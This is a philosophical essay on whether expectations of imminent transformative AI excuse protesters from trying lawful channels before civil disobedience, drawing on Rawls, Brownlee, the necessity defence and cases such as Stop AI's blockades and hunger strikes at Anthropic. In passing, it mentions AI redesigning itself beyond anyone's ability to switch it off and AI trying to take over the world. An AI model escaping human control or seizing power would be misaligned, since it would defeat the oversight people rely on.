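# Short AI Timelines and the Last-Resort Test for Unlawful Protest

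## The last-resort test for unlawful protest

Civil disobedience is an open, conscientious breach of law meant to change a law, a policy or the conduct of a powerful body. Philosophers who defend it usually say that people may break the law in protest only as a last resort, when no reasonable lawful alternative remains. Suppose a woman expects an AI company to build a dangerous system within three years. She could start with a petition, a letter to her representative and a permitted march past the company's office, or she could sit down in front of the office door tomorrow and stay until the police remove her. If the last-resort condition applies to her, she must try the lawful steps first, or at least have some reason to think they would fail. She will probably answer that there is no time for them. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what "last resort" requires, and philosophers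 and judges have meant different things by it.

### Civil disobedience and the AI terms

Most modern discussion starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defined civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually done to change the law or government policy. Rawls expected the protester to act openly and accept the legal penalty, which helps convince the majority that she is sincere and respects the law in general. He had governments in mind as the target, but later theorists have added banks, laboratories, health insurers and private universities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Civil Disobedience*, and an AI company fits that list.

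Civil disobedience is direct when the protester breaks the law she objects to, as Rosa Parks did when she kept her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. It is indirect when she breaks a law she doesn't object to in order to draw attention to her cause, as anti-war protesters did when they held sit-ins in government buildings. Rawls accepted both kinds. Citizens have no way to disobey some policies directly, such as foreign policy, and sometimes breaking the contested law would be absurd. Nobody should commit treason to protest against a vague and harsh treason statute, for example. The woman at the door is protesting indirectly. No law requires her to help build AI, so she breaks the law on trespass or obstruction instead, and that will count against her in court.

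She fears a form of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". The definition still sets a very high bar, and Luke Muehlhauser (2019) found, in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, that most people misunderstood it when they first met it. A timeline is a forecast of when AI of some stated level will arrive, usually a spread of probabilities over many years. Someone who "expects" it within three years may put the odds at 90 per cent or at 51, and the difference affects how strong their case is for skipping a petition.

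One reason people give for short timelines is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their successors, so that progress speeds up. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said this had not yet happened and was not inevitable, but might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted the company's co-founder Jack Clark as saying it would mean that each version of Claude, the company's model, could build the next one without human involvement.

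### What Rawls required

Rawls's last-resort condition, stated in section 57 of *A Theory of Justice*, requires that dissenters have already made the normal appeals to the political majority in good faith and that those appeals have failed. His examples of failure are political parties that are indifferent to the minority's claims or will not accommodate them, attempts at repeal that the majority ignores, and legal demonstrations that achieve nothing. Rawls wrote that since civil disobedience is a last resort, "we should be sure that it is necessary."

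He then added a qualifier that some of his readers omit. His condition does not require dissenters to have exhausted their legal means, which would be impossible because a citizen with free speech can always repeat an appeal. The protester does need evidence about the majority. If past efforts have shown it to be "immovable or apathetic", she may reasonably think further attempts fruitless, and she has met the condition.

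Rawls's own condition is much weaker than a requirement to exhaust every legal option. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rawls, "The Justification of Civil Disobedience"* give the condition as a demand that all other ordinary avenues "have been closed off", and then ask whether Rawls set the bar too high. That wording does set it too high, because an activist can always write another letter to Congress or wait for another election, as Peter Suber (1999) observed in *Civil Disobedience*. A rule that requires exhaustion therefore in effect bans civil disobedience. Protesters can satisfy Rawls's own condition with fairly ordinary evidence, such as bills that died in committee or party leaders who refused to meet them.

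The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes Rawls to count earlier appeals by other people, in which case the woman at the door need not have lobbied anyone herself and can point to the record of those who asked for the same thing before her. Rawls never said how long that record has to be. He wrote of "a decent period of time" for political appeals and, in summarizing his conditions, of a violation that had lasted "over an extended period of time in the face of normal political opposition". He was thinking of existing wrongs, such as the denial of the vote to a minority, that the majority has had ample opportunity to put right. A forecast harm has not happened yet, the majority may hardly have considered it, and the evidence of indifference that Rawls wanted takes time to collect. But he called the condition a presumption and allowed that some extreme cases might be exempt from it.

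Rawls himself mentioned lack of time, but in connection with conscientious refusal, his name for declining to obey an order on grounds of conscience. He thought such refusal often needs no prior appeal. A soldier, for example, need not carry out an inherently evil command while waiting for a higher authority to review it. Rawls noted that refusers may have no hope of changing policy and no time to make their case, but they are not trying to persuade anyone. Civil disobedience is a special kind of appeal to the public, so Rawls thought dissenters usually had to try lawful appeals first.

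Besides last resort, Rawls wanted the wrong to be substantial and clear, preferably a breach of equal basic liberties. He advised against disobedience over most economic policy because judgments about it depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and a mass of statistics. His reasoning plausibly applies to AI policy too. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to anti-nuclear protest on similar grounds. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary, but his reply doesn't remove the last-resort condition.

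Proportionality is separate from last resort and compares the harm the protest does with the harm the protesters want to prevent. If the stakes are as high as the woman at the door believes, blocking an entrance is plainly proportionate, but perhaps she should still have petitioned first. Chance of success is the likelihood that the protest will bring about the change. Rawls treated it as a question of prudence for people who already have the right to disobey.

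### Why lawful means come first

One reason for the condition is political equality. In a democracy, the woman at the door has the same say on AI policy as everyone else, and she takes more than her share when she breaks the law to force the issue. Critics of civil disobedience have called this arrogance, and even a form of political blackmail. In *Punishing the Last Citizens?*, the criminal law scholar Ivó Coca-Vila (2023) makes the charge against climate protesters, and his argument would also apply to AI. He argues that when reasonable people disagree about a question already on the public agenda, protesters who break the law put their own opinions above those of other citizens. Trying the lawful channels first partly answers this charge, because it gives other citizens a chance to hear the case and decide.

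Lawbreaking also does harm, even in a good cause. A blocked door holds up receptionists and couriers who decide nothing about AI, and Rawls said that a full account must allow for injury to innocent third parties. He also held that groups with equally strong cases have an equal right to disobey, and worried that if all of them used it at once, respect for the law could break down and the public could lose sight of what each group was appealing for. Robert Jubb (2019), in *Disaggregating Political Authority*, explains Rawls's restrictions as a matter of assurance. If every group that lost a vote could turn to disobedience, citizens could no longer be confident that others were doing their part.

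A protester can also be sincere and wrong. Rawls remarked that on complicated questions it is hard to check the influence of self-interest and prejudice, and that an injured minority is tempted to think its claims as strong as anyone's. Hearings, lawsuits and public debate expose a claim to people with strong motives to find its flaws, before a mistake harms bystanders.

A shortage of time affects some of these reasons more than others. It makes waiting more harmful, and that harm can outweigh the harm of blocking a door. But it doesn't entitle the protester to more say than anyone else or make her forecast more accurate, and people in a hurry probably check their forecasts less.

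### Those who doubt the condition

Some of the best-known practitioners of unlawful protest had little patience with the last-resort test. Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay a tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, complained that legal channels take too long and said he was born to live, not to lobby. Martin Luther King Jr. argued that after a certain point patience with an injustice perpetuates it, and that the struggle against segregation, which he counted as 340 years old, had passed that point long ago. The pacifist A. J. Muste thought that using legal channels against unjust laws meant taking part in an evil machine.

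King supports the case for urgent protest less than he seems to, though he is the figure its defenders would most like to have on their side. He objected to a wait that Black Americans had already endured, while a person with a three-year forecast is objecting to one that has barely begun. As Suber notes, King also pressed for negotiation before he turned to disobedience.

Academics who doubt the last-resort condition tend to question the duty it rests on. Many recent theorists, including Kimberley Brownlee and Robin Celikates, start out sceptical that citizens have any general moral duty to obey the law. Without that duty, lawbreaking as such needs no special defence, and there is much less reason to require protesters to try lawful means first. Joseph Raz, by contrast, held that citizens of a liberal democracy should express their grievances through legal channels, though he granted that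 individual acts of disobedience could be justified even there.

Jubb disagrees with critics who find Rawls too strict, and thinks his theory is "too permissive rather than too restrictive". Rawls wrote his conditions only for a "nearly just" society. Jubb finds three criteria for such a society in the text: its principles do not favour narrow class interests, the burden of injustice falls more or less evenly on different groups in the long run, and nobody is denied basic liberties. On his reading, very few present-day societies qualify, and Britain and the United States do not. In a society that falls short, Rawls saw no difficulty in peaceful lawbreaking against injustice, and his last-resort condition does not apply.

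Jubb thinks Rawls was wrong to treat a state's authority as all or nothing, because that leaves no way to distinguish a campaign of sabotage from a series of sit-ins. Even where the law as such has no claim on protesters, he allows, they may have duties to choose effective means and to avoid unnecessary harm. Those duties can support a weaker last-resort rule, under which protesters should not block a door if a petition would work as well, since the blockade would do needless harm. The woman with the three-year forecast may escape Rawls's version by arguing that her country is not nearly just, but that argument does not exempt her from the weaker rule, which depends on whether lawful means would work in the time left.

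### The necessity defence

Courts meet the same problem in a narrower form. The necessity defence is open to defendants who broke the law to avert a greater harm, and its classic cases are physical emergencies: a prisoner escapes from a burning jail, or a person lost in the woods takes food from a cabin. No single definition holds across the United States, as Schwartz notes in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, and other countries have their own. Coca-Vila nevertheless finds the same four elements in Anglo-American and Continental European law:

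- the defendant faced an imminent evil;
- the criminal act was an appropriate way to avert it;
- the act caused less harm than it avoided;
- the defendant had no reasonable legal alternative.

Judge Boochever (1991) set out the American federal version for the Ninth Circuit appeals court in *United States v. Schoon*. Under it, the defendant must also have reasonably expected a direct causal link between committing the crime and averting the harm. Vachon and Hamilton (2024), writing for the District of Columbia's bar association, list much the same requirements for climate protesters there. The defendant needs every element, and a federal judge can rule the defence out if the evidence for any of them is too weak.

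The requirement of no legal alternative resembles the moral last-resort test but can be far harsher. Boochever held that in indirect civil disobedience, legal alternatives are never exhausted while Congress could still act, however unlikely it is to do so. Rawls, by contrast, did not require protesters to keep making legal appeals indefinitely. Coca-Vila reaches a result similar to Boochever's on theoretical grounds. He argues that the requirement concerns who has the authority to decide, and that climate policy belongs to elected parliaments and the officials who carry out their laws. On his view, a citizen has no defence even if she correctly finds that no lawful method would work in time, though that finding would count heavily in her favour under a moral last-resort test.

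Rawls's condition also does not require imminence or direct causation. He wanted a record of failed appeals, but did not require disaster to be close. He did not expect a single protest to end the wrong, because the protester addresses the majority, and the majority has to act. A sit-in at an AI company's door can work only in this indirect way, since it halts no project unless a legislature or the company's own managers respond.

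The consequences of the verdict also differ. Rawls's protester can be morally in the right and still accept her punishment. A defendant who succeeds with necessity has committed no legal wrong, and Coca-Vila points out that in Continental systems the police therefore may not stop the next person from doing the same. He would refuse climate protesters the defence, leave open the moral worth of their actions, and give them lighter sentences than ordinary offenders. Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, instead outlines an excuse for nonviolent climate activists based on the demands of deep conviction. Such an excuse would spare the protester without making her act lawful for everyone else.

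## The argument from short timelines and who makes it

"There is no time" is a short answer, but the woman at the company's door needs several separate claims to be true before it excuses her from writing a petition. Written out in full, the urgency argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI threatens a very grave harm, possibly human extinction.
2. The window, meaning the time during which action can still prevent that harm, may close within a few years.
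3. Lawful channels take longer than that to stop or limit AI development.
4. Unlawful protest can act sooner.
5. Nobody has to try a method first if it cannot work in time.
6. So protesters may break the law now, without trying lawful channels first.

Activists tend to state only two or three of these claims. Many people who reject the conclusion accept that the harm would be grave, so the dispute is mostly about the other claims. Estimates of how much time is left to act depend on forecasts of transformative AI, and on whether governments could still act after it arrives. The time it has taken to pass AI laws, including emergency measures, can help show how quickly lawful channels work. Studies of earlier movements, especially the climate movement, can help show whether lawbreaking gets results faster. The rule about hopeless methods is a moral claim that philosophers have examined, and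 courts handle it in their own way when a defendant pleads necessity.

Even before we consider the evidence, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The window *may* close soon, but the rule excuses people only from methods that *cannot* work in time. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the window closes within three years. A three-year campaign for a law then has a 70 per cent chance of finishing in time. Her argument also needs a claim about how high the risk of being too late must be to excuse her from trying.

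The claims about lawful and unlawful methods are also in tension. If the protesters want a statute and legislatures are too slow to pass one, a blockade depends on the same slow legislatures as a petition. The protesters can reply that disruption makes legislators act faster, or that it pressures the company directly, but they would need separate evidence for either reply.

### Waived, met or easier to meet

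People who accept all five premises can still mean different things by the conclusion. Some mean that an emergency waives the last-resort test, so protesters don't have to explain what lawful channels could have done. Rawls left a little room for this view when he allowed that extreme cases might be exempt. Others mean that the test still applies and protesters have already met it, because no lawful alternative could work in the time left. One could also hold that the test applies with a lower standard of proof. Protesters would then have to show that lawful channels are probably too slow, but weak evidence would be enough because a mistake could be fatal.

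The difference matters when someone offers a lawful alternative. Suppose a state legislator tells the woman that a bill to restrict self-improving AI could become law by spring. If the emergency exempts her from the test, she can ignore him. If she claims to have met the test, he has given her a reason to think she hasn't, and she must either show that the bill will fail or end her unlawful protest and support it. Under a lower standard of proof, she may continue if the bill's passage looks doubtful, but not if it is likely to pass.

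The rule about hopeless methods is a reading of what "last resort" means and exempts nobody from the test, so it supports only the claim that she has met it. To claim that the test is waived, she would need to argue separately that grave danger suspends the duty to try lawful means. She could justify a lower standard of proof only by arguing from the consequences of errors, as activists have done.

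### Stop AI on the time left

Stop AI comes closest to making the whole argument. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* ranks it as the most radical of those groups. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other members after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

In an undated proposal, written no earlier than December 2024, Stop AI asked governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. The group conceded that it might be wrong to expect AGI within a year or two, and said it would be fine if five years passed without it. But it argued that "we can not be wrong on short timelines", and that if AGI is a year or two away, people have to do "everything possible,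 short of violence, to stop it now". Stop AI expects it to be too late once AI is better than the best human expert at inventing new AI, because AI could then redesign itself into something nobody can switch off.

This is an argument for a lower standard of proof, and it works only if false alarms do very little harm. Stop AI considers the harm to its own members, reasoning that their criminal records will not matter if everyone is dead. It leaves out the people held up by a blockade and the citizens who disagree. If the only error that counts is failing to act on a real threat, it is also hard to see why "everything possible" should exclude violence. Stop AI answers that violence doesn't work, citing research by Erica Chenoweth that it reads as showing nonviolence to be twice as effective. That is a sensible answer, but it means that urgency alone does not justify a method, so blockades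 have to work too. The group admits that peaceful civil disobedience may fail but thinks it is worth trying anyway.

Stop AI offers much less argument that lawful channels are too slow. It complains that companies produce new systems faster than officials can understand them. It also calls the United States government "tyrannical" for refusing to protect people from AI, but that is a charge of unwillingness rather than slowness. If the charge were true, protesters might meet Rawls's condition in the ordinary way, without a forecast. Yet the same proposal cites a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent AI superintelligence. Rawls's dissenters faced an immovable majority, whereas Stop AI believes the majority already agrees with it. It objects to officials who have not acted on that view, and lobbying and elections exist partly to pressure or replace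 such officials.

The group claims on its website that non-violent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). One plan in the proposal is to bring 3.5 per cent of the population into active protest, or roughly 12 million people in the United States, but the proposal also includes the claim that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading company offices and data centres.

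Stop AI had already made that second claim when it announced its first barricade of OpenAI, planned for 21 October 2024, and one of the organisers promptly toned it down. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), the organiser wrote that a small blockade could be a nuisance to the company and draw public attention, but that stopping AI development would take many communities acting together. This is a more believable account of what a sit-in can do, but it describes the start of a long campaign, and according to the urgency argument there is no time for one.

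By July 2025 the group was writing that "the danger might well be imminent". Stop AI (2025) supported this in a press release by citing the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would try to take over the world in the next five to twenty years. Even five years would include two congressional elections. The same release announced an ordinary demonstration, a peaceful two-hour protest outside OpenAI's office.

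### Blockades and occupations in 2026

Reichstadter protested at a company's doors again on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that more than 100 people demonstrated outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and that police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would each get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

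The demonstrators wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which fits the urgency argument because such a ban is useful only if it comes before the technology does. They could cite Anthropic itself on how little time there might be. The company warned on its website that self-improving AI could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", a line quoted in KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). But KQED also found people there who were worried about an AI bubble, a financial concern with no obvious bearing on whether a petition would take too long. Short timelines also applied equally to all of the hundred or more demonstrators, yet only about four broke the law.

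The occupation of OpenAI's Washington office three months earlier had little to do with timelines. On 10 August 2026 more than 30 student activists entered the building's lobby and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, names the organisers as the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group. One of the students, Raya Gupta, spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech". She said that failing to act now would endanger her generation's future, but she gave no date after which action would be useless.

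Some of the students held signs reading "OpenAI bought my senator", alleging that a lawful channel was corrupt. A corrupt channel can be futile however much time remains, so the students could argue that unlawful protest was a last resort without taking a view on when transformative AI will arrive. They would have to show that money had made appeals to their representatives futile. But actions across more than 20 states that month called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech", which suggests that the organisers still thought some politicians could be persuaded.

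Other defences of disruption also don't depend on how much time is left. Wynd Kaufmyn, the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI, said her aim was to "sound the alarm". In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026) uses her case to defend disruption on democratic grounds, and sees the threat to democracy in AI's intolerance of thinking and questioning.

### Hunger strikes

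Four days after the arrests at Anthropic, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside the same building. He had reached his tenth day without food by 2 December, when Pho (2026) described the protest in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. Callender said he could go 40 days or more. His main demand was that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement.

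A hunger strike is about as drastic as peaceful protest gets, and it is lawful. Callender might die of it, but he has not blocked anyone's way or taken a decision out of anyone else's hands. Someone who accepts that the harm is grave and the window short can therefore take extreme action immediately without breaking the law. To justify breaking the law on grounds of urgency, protesters have to show that a blockade would achieve something in the time left that a fast, a strike or a mass march would not. Perhaps it would, since arrests bring publicity and a closed entrance costs a company money. But Callender's lawful protest on a pavement also brought a good deal of publicity.

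He had not given up on government either. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt its AI work and put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. He would also stop if governments ratified a treaty halting further AI development, or if California or the federal government used executive powers to halt self-improvement work inside the country. He also asked Californians to telephone Governor Gavin Newsom's office and press for a special legislative session. All the government action he wants would go through lawful channels, and his fast is an attempt to speed it up. On Thanksgiving, the fourth day of his fast, he wrote that "we still seem to have an opportunity to improve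 our situation" (reproduced in Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026).

Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic in September 2025, and SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported on the fast two weeks in. He delivered a letter asking the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. The fast lasted 30 days. In March 2026 he joined a march on the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported that the march's organiser, Michaël Trazzi, who had held his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could endanger the human race. By the time Reichstadter blocked Anthropic's doors that November, he had already appealed to the company lawfully, so he no longer had to rely entirely on the argument that time was short. Rawls, however,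 asked for appeals to the political majority, and Reichstadter had blocked OpenAI's doors before he made any of these appeals to Anthropic. He still has a better claim to have met the last-resort test than a newcomer who starts with a blockade.

### Those who share the fear and keep to lawful means

Plenty of people who believe time is equally short have stayed within the law. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI could kill everyone this decade, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Coxon publicly accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives" and later joined the rally outside Anthropic. Resigning took no longer than a blockade would have, and the public learned something from it about what people inside the company believed.

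PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, has put much of its volunteers' effort into contacting politicians. One volunteer described in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* how members share sample emails to members of parliament and compare the replies, and how an experienced volunteer will join a newcomer's first meeting or go instead. The volunteer who described this work felt unsuited to advocacy and unsure how to measure it, but thought it an effective way to help because so few people were doing it. The work is slow, but it also produces the evidence that a last-resort claim needs, since a file of unanswered emails and fruitless meetings would show fairly well that politicians were immovable.

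The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a stronger reason for relying on law. He expects superhuman AI, built with anything like today's methods, to kill everyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that only an international ban could prevent this, because shutting down one company or driving it out of one city would leave the rest of the industry working. His draft treaty would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He adds that desperation does not make an ineffective act effective. Yudkowsky is arguing against unlawful violence, and he notes that nonviolent movements succeed more often, so he has not ruled out a peaceful sit-in. But his point about single companies counts against any blockade that its organisers expect to stop AI directly. It does not count against a sit-in meant to win public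 support for the treaty, though such a sit-in could not stop AI any sooner than the treaty does.

By November 2026 some people in AI safety had come to believe that self-improving AI might be only months away and had given up on legislation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call giving up premature and see the best hope of quick action in the states, especially California. They also quote the writer Kelsey Piper, who thinks people underestimate how fast Congress can move. Piper says that those who have given up on laws and treaties are left with persuading AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which Piper considers a terrible plan. That plan is lawful, though, so even people who are sure that legislation will come too late have an alternative to unlawful protest at a company's entrance.

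Summarising Pho's December report, the local news site Mission Local described a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and "their openness to drastic measures". Someone can believe a short forecast and still doubt that blockades help, so the gap doesn't show that advocates disbelieve their own forecasts. That doubt appeared in a reply to the 2023 forum post *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, which suggested roadblocks, office occupations and even sabotage of computing equipment, mainly because these tactics were neglected and might be highly effective. The reply raised the unilateralist's curse: when many people each decide alone whether to take a risky action, those who most overestimate its benefits will go ahead, even if most of the others rightly judge it harmful. The respondent feared that a blockade would turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work and polarise the public,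 and advised would-be blockaders to consult a larger group first. A short deadline leaves less time for that consultation, and it doesn't make the people who act alone more likely to be right.

Habit and self-interest probably also widen the gap. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that AI safety advocates have historically worked behind the scenes, in laboratories, government posts and think tanks, and began to build a mass movement only in the past couple of years. Worries about being taken seriously also encouraged caution, according to UnHerd. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks signed a public statement attacking Anthropic's safety record. He afterwards wrote, in a post that Hashim and colleagues quote, that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding. Groups that will not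 sign a statement for those reasons are very unlikely to hold a sit-in at the company's entrance, however little time they think is left.

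## How a lack of time can rule out lawful options

The urgency argument depends on the idea that nobody has to try a method first if it cannot work in time. This is probably the part of the argument with the best philosophical support. Brownlee (2023) explains what it means for a lawful method to be too slow in the *Expert Report* she wrote for the trial of two climate activists in British Columbia. The court accepted parts of her report as evidence, but not the pages on last resort, so that discussion can support the argument philosophically but has no legal authority.

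### Buckets on a burning house

Brownlee thinks civil disobedience is morally justified when it responds to an urgent wrong, comes as a last resort and uses means no harsher than the crisis calls for. She considers it a last resort when the reasonable legal alternatives are futile and likely to remain so. A method is absolutely futile if it could never achieve the result, just as standing on your head could never save a child drowning in a pond. It is relatively futile if it could work in principle but is too slow for the crisis. For example, throwing single buckets of water on a house fire may put it out after many hours, but the house will have burned down by then.

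Brownlee asks protesters to show only relative futility. If they had to show absolute futility, nobody in a democracy could justify civil disobedience, because citizens can always vote. Her example is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision in which the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. As she reads it, the Court told American women that they could always vote. She replies that thousands of women and girls would have to carry unwanted pregnancies to term between elections, which winning a later election would not undo.

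The woman at the AI company's door can use this argument with little change. She can grant that petitions, lawsuits and elections might eventually produce a ban on the system she fears, and still argue that a ban in five years would be too late to stop a system that arrives in three. Brownlee was thinking of crises that grow exponentially or may become impossible to remedy, and the woman believes AI is such a crisis.

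The bucket comparison makes her case look stronger than it is, however, because a single sit-in is a bucket too, like a single letter to a legislator. She has to compare a campaign of sit-ins with a campaign of letters, hearings, lawsuits and votes by many people, and estimate how long each would take to get the same result. Brownlee's own report quotes Erica Chenoweth as saying that successful civil resistance often takes "years – not weeks or months" to build enough pressure. If the woman is right that she has three years, a campaign of sit-ins that needs five is relatively futile too.

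### A young movement's record

Brownlee agrees with Rawls that a protester may rely on other people's failed appeals as well as her own. If many people's buckets have not put out the fire, she writes, it would be quixotic to think that one more will. She concludes that a first-time lawbreaker may be acting as a last resort just as much as an experienced one, and should not be thought less sincere.

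This helps a newcomer much more if the cause is old. Brownlee's model of justified disobedience is Rosa Parks, who joined the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1943 and spent the next decade pressing for voter registration, desegregation and justice for Black victims of violence. By the time police arrested her in December 1955, she had done twelve years of lawful work, and many others had worked longer. AI safety advocates began to build a mass movement only in the past couple of years, so a newcomer to it can rely on only a short record of lawful work by others.

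If she relies on other people's failed appeals, she also has to consider their successes. A law that other campaigners won last year weakens her case, because it is evidence that legislators can be persuaded to act. The failed appeals should also have asked for roughly what she wants. Legislators who ignored a call to halt all advanced AI may never have considered a narrower ban on self-improving systems, so their silence doesn't show that they are apathetic about the narrower ban.

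A young movement can reply that relative futility is about speed, which people can sometimes judge without a long record. If a house will burn down in ten minutes and the fire engine is an hour away, the neighbours don't have to wait for it before breaking into a locked shed for a hose. Brownlee similarly argues that even if governments are beginning to show political will on climate policy, the crisis may be outpacing ordinary efforts to encourage it. So the woman doesn't have to prove that the majority won't change its mind if she can show that even a willing majority would act too late. But that is harder to show, because willing legislatures can move much faster than reluctant ones. If a bill sat in committee for three years when nobody cared about it, that is poor evidence of how long it would take in an emergency.

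### Rawls's extreme cases

Some defenders of urgent protest may prefer to avoid the question of speed. Rawls wrote that some cases may be so extreme that people have no duty to try only legal means first. He imagined a legislature that forbids the religion of a weak and defenceless minority, and thought nobody could expect its members to oppose the law through normal politics. He added that even civil disobedience might be much too mild, since the majority had "already convicted itself of wantonly unjust and overtly hostile aims".

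In Rawls's example, the majority's hostility makes the case extreme and excuses the sect from normal politics. A shortage of time is neither necessary nor sufficient for this excuse, as two changes to the example show. Suppose the legislature bans the religion but delays the ban for ten years. The sect has plenty of time, but the majority is just as hostile, so Rawls's reason for excusing the sect still applies. Now suppose that a careless clause in a building code will close the sect's only temple next week, and no legislator has noticed. Time is very short, but nobody is hostile, and the obvious first step is to telephone the legislator who wrote the clause.

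The sect is also worse off than the woman at the door while it waits, because its members can obey the law only by giving up their worship. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Rawls raise this difficulty about laws such as those on fugitive slaves, where people who must comply while they pursue legal channels may have to compromise their integrity. The woman compromises nothing comparable by keeping off the company's steps while she lobbies.

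She could reply that Rawls offered the religious ban only as an example, and that the death of everyone is more extreme than the persecution of a sect. Rawls accepted that people could give other arguments for civil disobedience. But the size of the harm was not what made normal politics hopeless for the sect. A very large danger may make legislators more willing to listen, since they and their families would die too. His exception would fit AI better if officials knew the danger was real and let companies go ahead for money, but that argument is about corruption and does not depend on how much time is left.

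### King's answer to "Wait"

In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King Jr. criticized people who told protesters to be patient. He wrote, as quoted in the MIT notes, that he had yet to join a direct-action campaign that was "well timed" in the eyes of people who had not suffered unduly from segregation. He had heard the word "Wait" for years, and it had "almost always meant 'Never.'" He especially criticized the white moderate who shared his goal but, in a line that Brownlee quotes, "believes he can set the timetable for another man's freedom".

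King was responding to an injustice that already existed. Each further delay harmed Black Americans, who were already owed their rights, but did not harm the moderates who urged patience. The woman at the door is predicting a harm, and those who tell her to wait would be among its victims, so they are not quite like the moderates King described, who protected their own comfort while others suffered.

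Her case for hurrying is stronger than King's in one way. A civil rights law that came ten years late would still have freed living people, whereas a ban that came after humans had lost control of AI might protect nobody. If she is right about how little time is left, waiting too long really does mean never. But she has to infer this from a forecast, while King could rely on decades of experience.

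King was impatient, but he was still careful about timing. According to the MIT notes, the organisers of the Birmingham campaign timed it for the Easter shopping season because they wanted it to be effective.

### Acting before the danger is near

Self-defence is a closer comparison, because people who defend themselves are also trying to stop something that has not happened yet. Most American states allow a person to use force only against an imminent attack. The Model Penal Code, a template for many states' laws, is looser. Under section 3.04 (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Defenses*), the person must believe that force is "immediately necessary" to protect himself against unlawful force "on the present occasion". Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, quotes the official commentary to show that the drafters chose these words to avoid requiring imminence. They were thinking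 of cases such as an assailant who is about to leave and fetch reinforcements, where the victim may have to stop him now to prevent an overwhelming attack later.

The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson stated the general principle that the proper question is "not the immediacy of the threat but the immediacy of the response" (quoted in Ferzan 2004, *Defending Imminence*). He imagined a kidnapper who says he will kill his captive in a week and who brings him food each morning. The captive can kill the kidnapper and escape on any of those mornings, and Robinson thought he need not wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife. In another of Robinson's examples, the crew of a leaking ship must mutiny before the danger is near, because later it will be too late to turn back.

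The leaking ship is a good example of the urgency argument because the crew's last chance to prevent the disaster comes before the day it happens. A strict rule of imminence would make them wait until mutiny was pointless. If the woman is right that AI will soon be beyond anyone's control, she is in the same position, even if the worst harm comes years later. Imminence is therefore a poor moral test for harms of this kind, however courts treat it.

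A real crew faced a similar choice in 1834 and, according to the court record, asked their captain twice to turn back before they broke the law. The *Merrimack*, a 29-year-old ship, left Boston for Rio de Janeiro with a leak whose extent the captain had tried to conceal. The sailors discovered it on the way out of port and asked to go back for repairs. The captain refused, but said he would return if the leak got worse. Four days out they ran into a gale and spent the night at the pumps. They asked again, and he offered only to stop at the Western Islands if he had to. They then refused to work, and some hours later he agreed to turn round.

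In *United States v. Ashton*, prosecutors charged sailors with attempting a revolt. Justice Joseph Story said that a crew may refuse to sail on in an unseaworthy ship. He was inclined to excuse the sailors even if the ship's condition was doubtful, as long as they had acted honestly and on reasonable grounds. The prosecutor then dropped the case.

The gale had already reached the *Merrimack* when its crew stopped work, so they had waited longer than Robinson's crew safely could. But even a crew that must act today has time to ask the captain first. Asking took a few minutes, and if he had agreed, they would have had no reason to mutiny. The sailors also had fewer alternatives than a protester on land, because they could not reach a court or legislature. Their refusal to work could turn the ship round, whereas a sit-in on a company's steps does not directly affect its research.

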